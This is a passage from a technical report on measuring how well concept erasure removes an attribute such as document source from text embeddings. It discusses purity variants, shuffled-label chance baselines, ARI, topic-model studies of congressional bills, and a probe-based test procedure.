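The harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity is low when either is low. This corrects the worst effect of small clusters, which is that purity is perfect when each document is its own cluster. In the example, that clustering has a harmonic mean of 0.40. The harmonic mean is not corrected for chance, however, and a single cluster of all twelve documents scores 0.50, the same as the k-means clusters before erasure.

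Studies compute this mean in two ways. *TopicProphet* (2025) gives the plain harmonic mean of the two totals. Raffel and colleagues describe the same mean, which they call P1 and credit to Amigó and colleagues (2009), but their formula takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each cluster and its best-matching topic, then averages the results weighted by cluster size. The two versions agree throughout the table above but differ slightly for the earlier case of 50 health and 50 defence documents in clusters of 1 and 99, where the first gives 0.673 and the second 0.665.

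Papers use the word "purity" for different measures. *TopicProphet* uses it as a heading for the harmonic mean. Fränti's review defines it by matching each true group to its best cluster, which this report calls inverse purity. Raffel and colleagues use "purity score" for a label-free measure of how much two clusters overlap in the embedding space. A reader should check the formula before comparing purity scores from different papers.

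Fränti prefers measures that match clusters in both directions or pair them one to one. Clustering accuracy, for example, pairs each cluster with at most one topic and counts the documents that belong to their cluster's topic. The six pairs score 0.50 on this measure because three of them are left without a topic.

### A shuffled-label baseline

An analyst who wants to keep purity, perhaps because it is easy to explain, can correct it for chance by shuffling the labels:

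1. Compute purity for the real clusters.
2. Leave the clusters alone and shuffle the labels among the documents, so that cluster sizes and label totals stay the same.
3. Compute purity again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 perhaps 1,000 times and average the results to get the chance level.
5. Count how many shuffles score at least as high as the real clusters, which shows whether luck could explain the score.

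The rescaled score is then

$$\frac{\text{purity} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

The rescaled score is 0 at the chance level and 1 when every cluster has a single label. In the twelve-document example, the chance level is 0.55 for topic and 0.65 for source. Erasure raises the rescaled topic score from −0.11 to 0.63 and lowers the rescaled source score from 0.52 to −0.43. For GIST-small on bills and news, where the chance level is about 0.09, rescaling changes topic purity from 0.380 to 0.32 before erasure and from 0.549 to 0.50 after erasure. The analyst should shuffle separately before and after erasure because the cluster sizes may have changed.

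Rescaling removes the reward for small random clusters but doesn't fix purity's other faults. The six pairs still score 1 for both topic and source. The clusters of bills and orders with a source purity of 0.69 still score about 0, because their chance level is also 0.69. When there are fewer clusters than topics, the best possible clustering scores below 1. With bills and news at k = 5, the limit is about 0.20. If every document is in its own cluster, purity and chance purity are both 1, so the score is undefined.

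The ordinary shuffle also penalizes a legitimate link between topic and source. In the earlier collection of 100 bills, mostly on health, and 100 articles, mostly on sport, clusters that match the topics perfectly have a source purity of 0.80. Shuffling the source labels across the whole collection gives a chance level of about 0.53 and a rescaled score of about 0.58, which makes it look as if erasure failed.

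If the analyst has topic labels, she can instead shuffle the source labels only among documents on the same topic. Each topic then keeps its mix of bills and articles, so the rescaled score measures only the source signal beyond what topic predicts. For the two topic clusters, the chance level becomes 0.80 and the rescaled score is 0. If k-means splits each topic by source, purity rises to 1 while the chance level stays near 0.80, so the rescaled score is 1.

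### Purity in topic models of congressional bills

Erasure research took purity from studies of topic models, which sort documents into themes. Fan and colleagues say they follow Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2016) in using it. Other studies that score topic models on congressional bills have since put more emphasis on measures that penalise scattered topics.

The main test collection has 8,024 bill summaries with 21 topic labels, and Raffel and colleagues attribute it to *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle and colleagues, 2022). They report P1, ARI and NMI in their main results, citing as precedents Hoyle and colleagues and *TopicGPT* (2023), which uses a language model to propose topics. *TopicProphet* adopts ARI and the harmonic mean from *TopicGPT* and applies them to news articles.

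The change matters because systems produce very different numbers of topics. *TopicGPT* found 79 topics in the bills at first and 24 after merging and pruning. Plain purity would tend to favour the longer list. The final list is also hard to judge by eye, since three annotators classed 50%, 8% and 38% of its topics as misaligned with the official ones.

Raffel and colleagues still report plain purity, but for a different purpose. They start with too many clusters on purpose, then use a language model to decide which ones to merge. On the bills, with 30, 40, 60 and 80 starting clusters, purity before merging was 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.72, and ARI after merging was 0.37, 0.41, 0.43 and 0.42. They take this as evidence that pure starting clusters help. However, their clustering algorithm builds a tree by repeatedly joining clusters. If all four sets came from one tree, the larger sets are subdivisions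 of the smaller ones, and purity could not have fallen as the number of clusters grew. The experiment changes purity and the number of clusters together, so it can't separate their effects, and Raffel and colleagues say that the number matters as much.

The comparison of finished systems shows why one score is not enough. On the bills, *TopicGPT* and *TopicMerge* tie on P1 at 0.57, but *TopicMerge* has a slightly higher ARI (0.42 against 0.40). On a collection of Wikipedia articles, *TopicGPT* has the higher P1 (0.74 against 0.72) but a much lower ARI (0.60 against 0.71).

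Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly continued to report several measures. The larger change is in erasure research, where Fan and colleagues used purity, ARI and searches, and Kiepura and colleagues added held-out documents and probes. Neither group reports a chance level for purity in its tables.

### A test procedure

A researcher who wants to test an eraser on bills and articles could combine these checks as follows:

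1. Fit the eraser on one part of the collection and test it on the rest. On the documents used for fitting, a linear probe fails by construction. Kiepura and colleagues also keep linked documents, such as summaries of the same case, on the same side of the split, so that the test documents are not near-copies of the fitting documents.
2. Cluster the test documents before and after erasure, and score both clusterings with topic and source labels. A fall in source purity is no success if topic purity collapses with it, and high topic purity is possible even when no cluster mixes sources.
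3. Repeat this for a range of k and draw the chance level on the same chart. Both purity and its chance level rise with k, and the gap between them is the informative part.
4. Run k-means from several starts at each k and keep the solution with the smallest total squared distance. Kiepura and colleagues used 20 starts. Keeping the solution with the best purity would let the labels influence the clusters. Repeating the test on several random splits then shows how much the scores vary.
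5. Train new linear and neural-network probes on the edited embeddings, both overall and within topics. Clusters can miss source information that a probe recovers, and a linear probe can miss information that a network recovers.
6. Search for matching documents, such as a bill and an article about that bill. Search does not depend on k, and it tests whether close neighbours make sense, which a cluster of a hundred documents can't show.
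7. Repeat the test with an edit that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If the scores improve as much, the improvement is no evidence that the eraser found the source.

Probing within topics is difficult when topics are small. Half of the bills and news collection has about 31 bills and 31 articles per topic, too few to train a separate probe on embeddings with 384 coordinates. The researcher can train one neural network on all the test documents, with topic as an extra input, and compute the AUC only from the roughly 20,000 pairs of a bill and an article on the same topic. A neural network can learn a different rule for each topic, whereas in a linear probe the extra input would only shift all scores within a topic by the same amount, leaving their ranking unchanged.

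The search test needs documents whose matches are already known. Kiepura and colleagues had known matches for court texts and some news articles, but not for the policy documents, so a researcher with bills and articles would have to match a sample by hand. When a document has several matches, Kiepura and colleagues leave all but the intended one out of the ranking so that the others don't lower its rank.

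The random edit is a useful control because scores can improve for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the eraser. In one test on Swiss court rulings, Kiepura and colleagues used LEACE to erase the rulings' coordinates along 32 random directions instead of their languages. The share of searches that found the same ruling in another language among the top ten results rose from 0.492 to 0.923. When they used directions learned by a sparse autoencoder and chosen for their link to the clusters, the share was 0.914. The edits differed more on the linear probe, whose AUC for language was 0.819 after the random edit and 0.616 after the autoencoder edit.

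The likely reason is that LEACE removes whatever varies with the coordinates it is given. Even random coordinates capture some of the largest differences between documents, which here were differences in language. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found something similar with word embeddings. Nullspace projection, which deletes many directions, beat mean projection, which deletes one, on some benchmarks of word similarity and bias, but adding random deletions to mean projection gave the same improvement.

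### Grouping documents and hiding an attribute

Steps 2 to 4 and the search test matter most to a researcher who only wants clusters by topic. Good results for her are higher topic ARI, source purity close to its chance level, and matches that are easier to find. If a probe can still identify the source, that is worth reporting but is no reason to reject the clusters.

A researcher will rarely have topic labels for the whole collection, but she can label a random sample after clustering. The baseline then matters more, because chance purity is higher when each cluster has few labelled documents. If she labels 210 documents spread over 21 clusters, each cluster has about ten, and chance topic purity is about 0.21 instead of the whole collection's 0.09. Shuffling the labels within the sample gives the right chance level. Comparing against 0.09 would make her clusters look better than they are.

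Anyone who must keep an attribute hidden, such as a hospital sharing patient data, needs to rely on the probes, since evenly mixed clusters are only weak evidence of erasure. The hospital should try several kinds of probe and report the most successful, since an attacker needs only one that works. It should also give the probes any information an attacker is likely to have, such as the diagnosis. It should train them on as many labelled examples as the attacker could collect, because a probe trained on 1,600 documents may fail where one trained on 100,000 would succeed.
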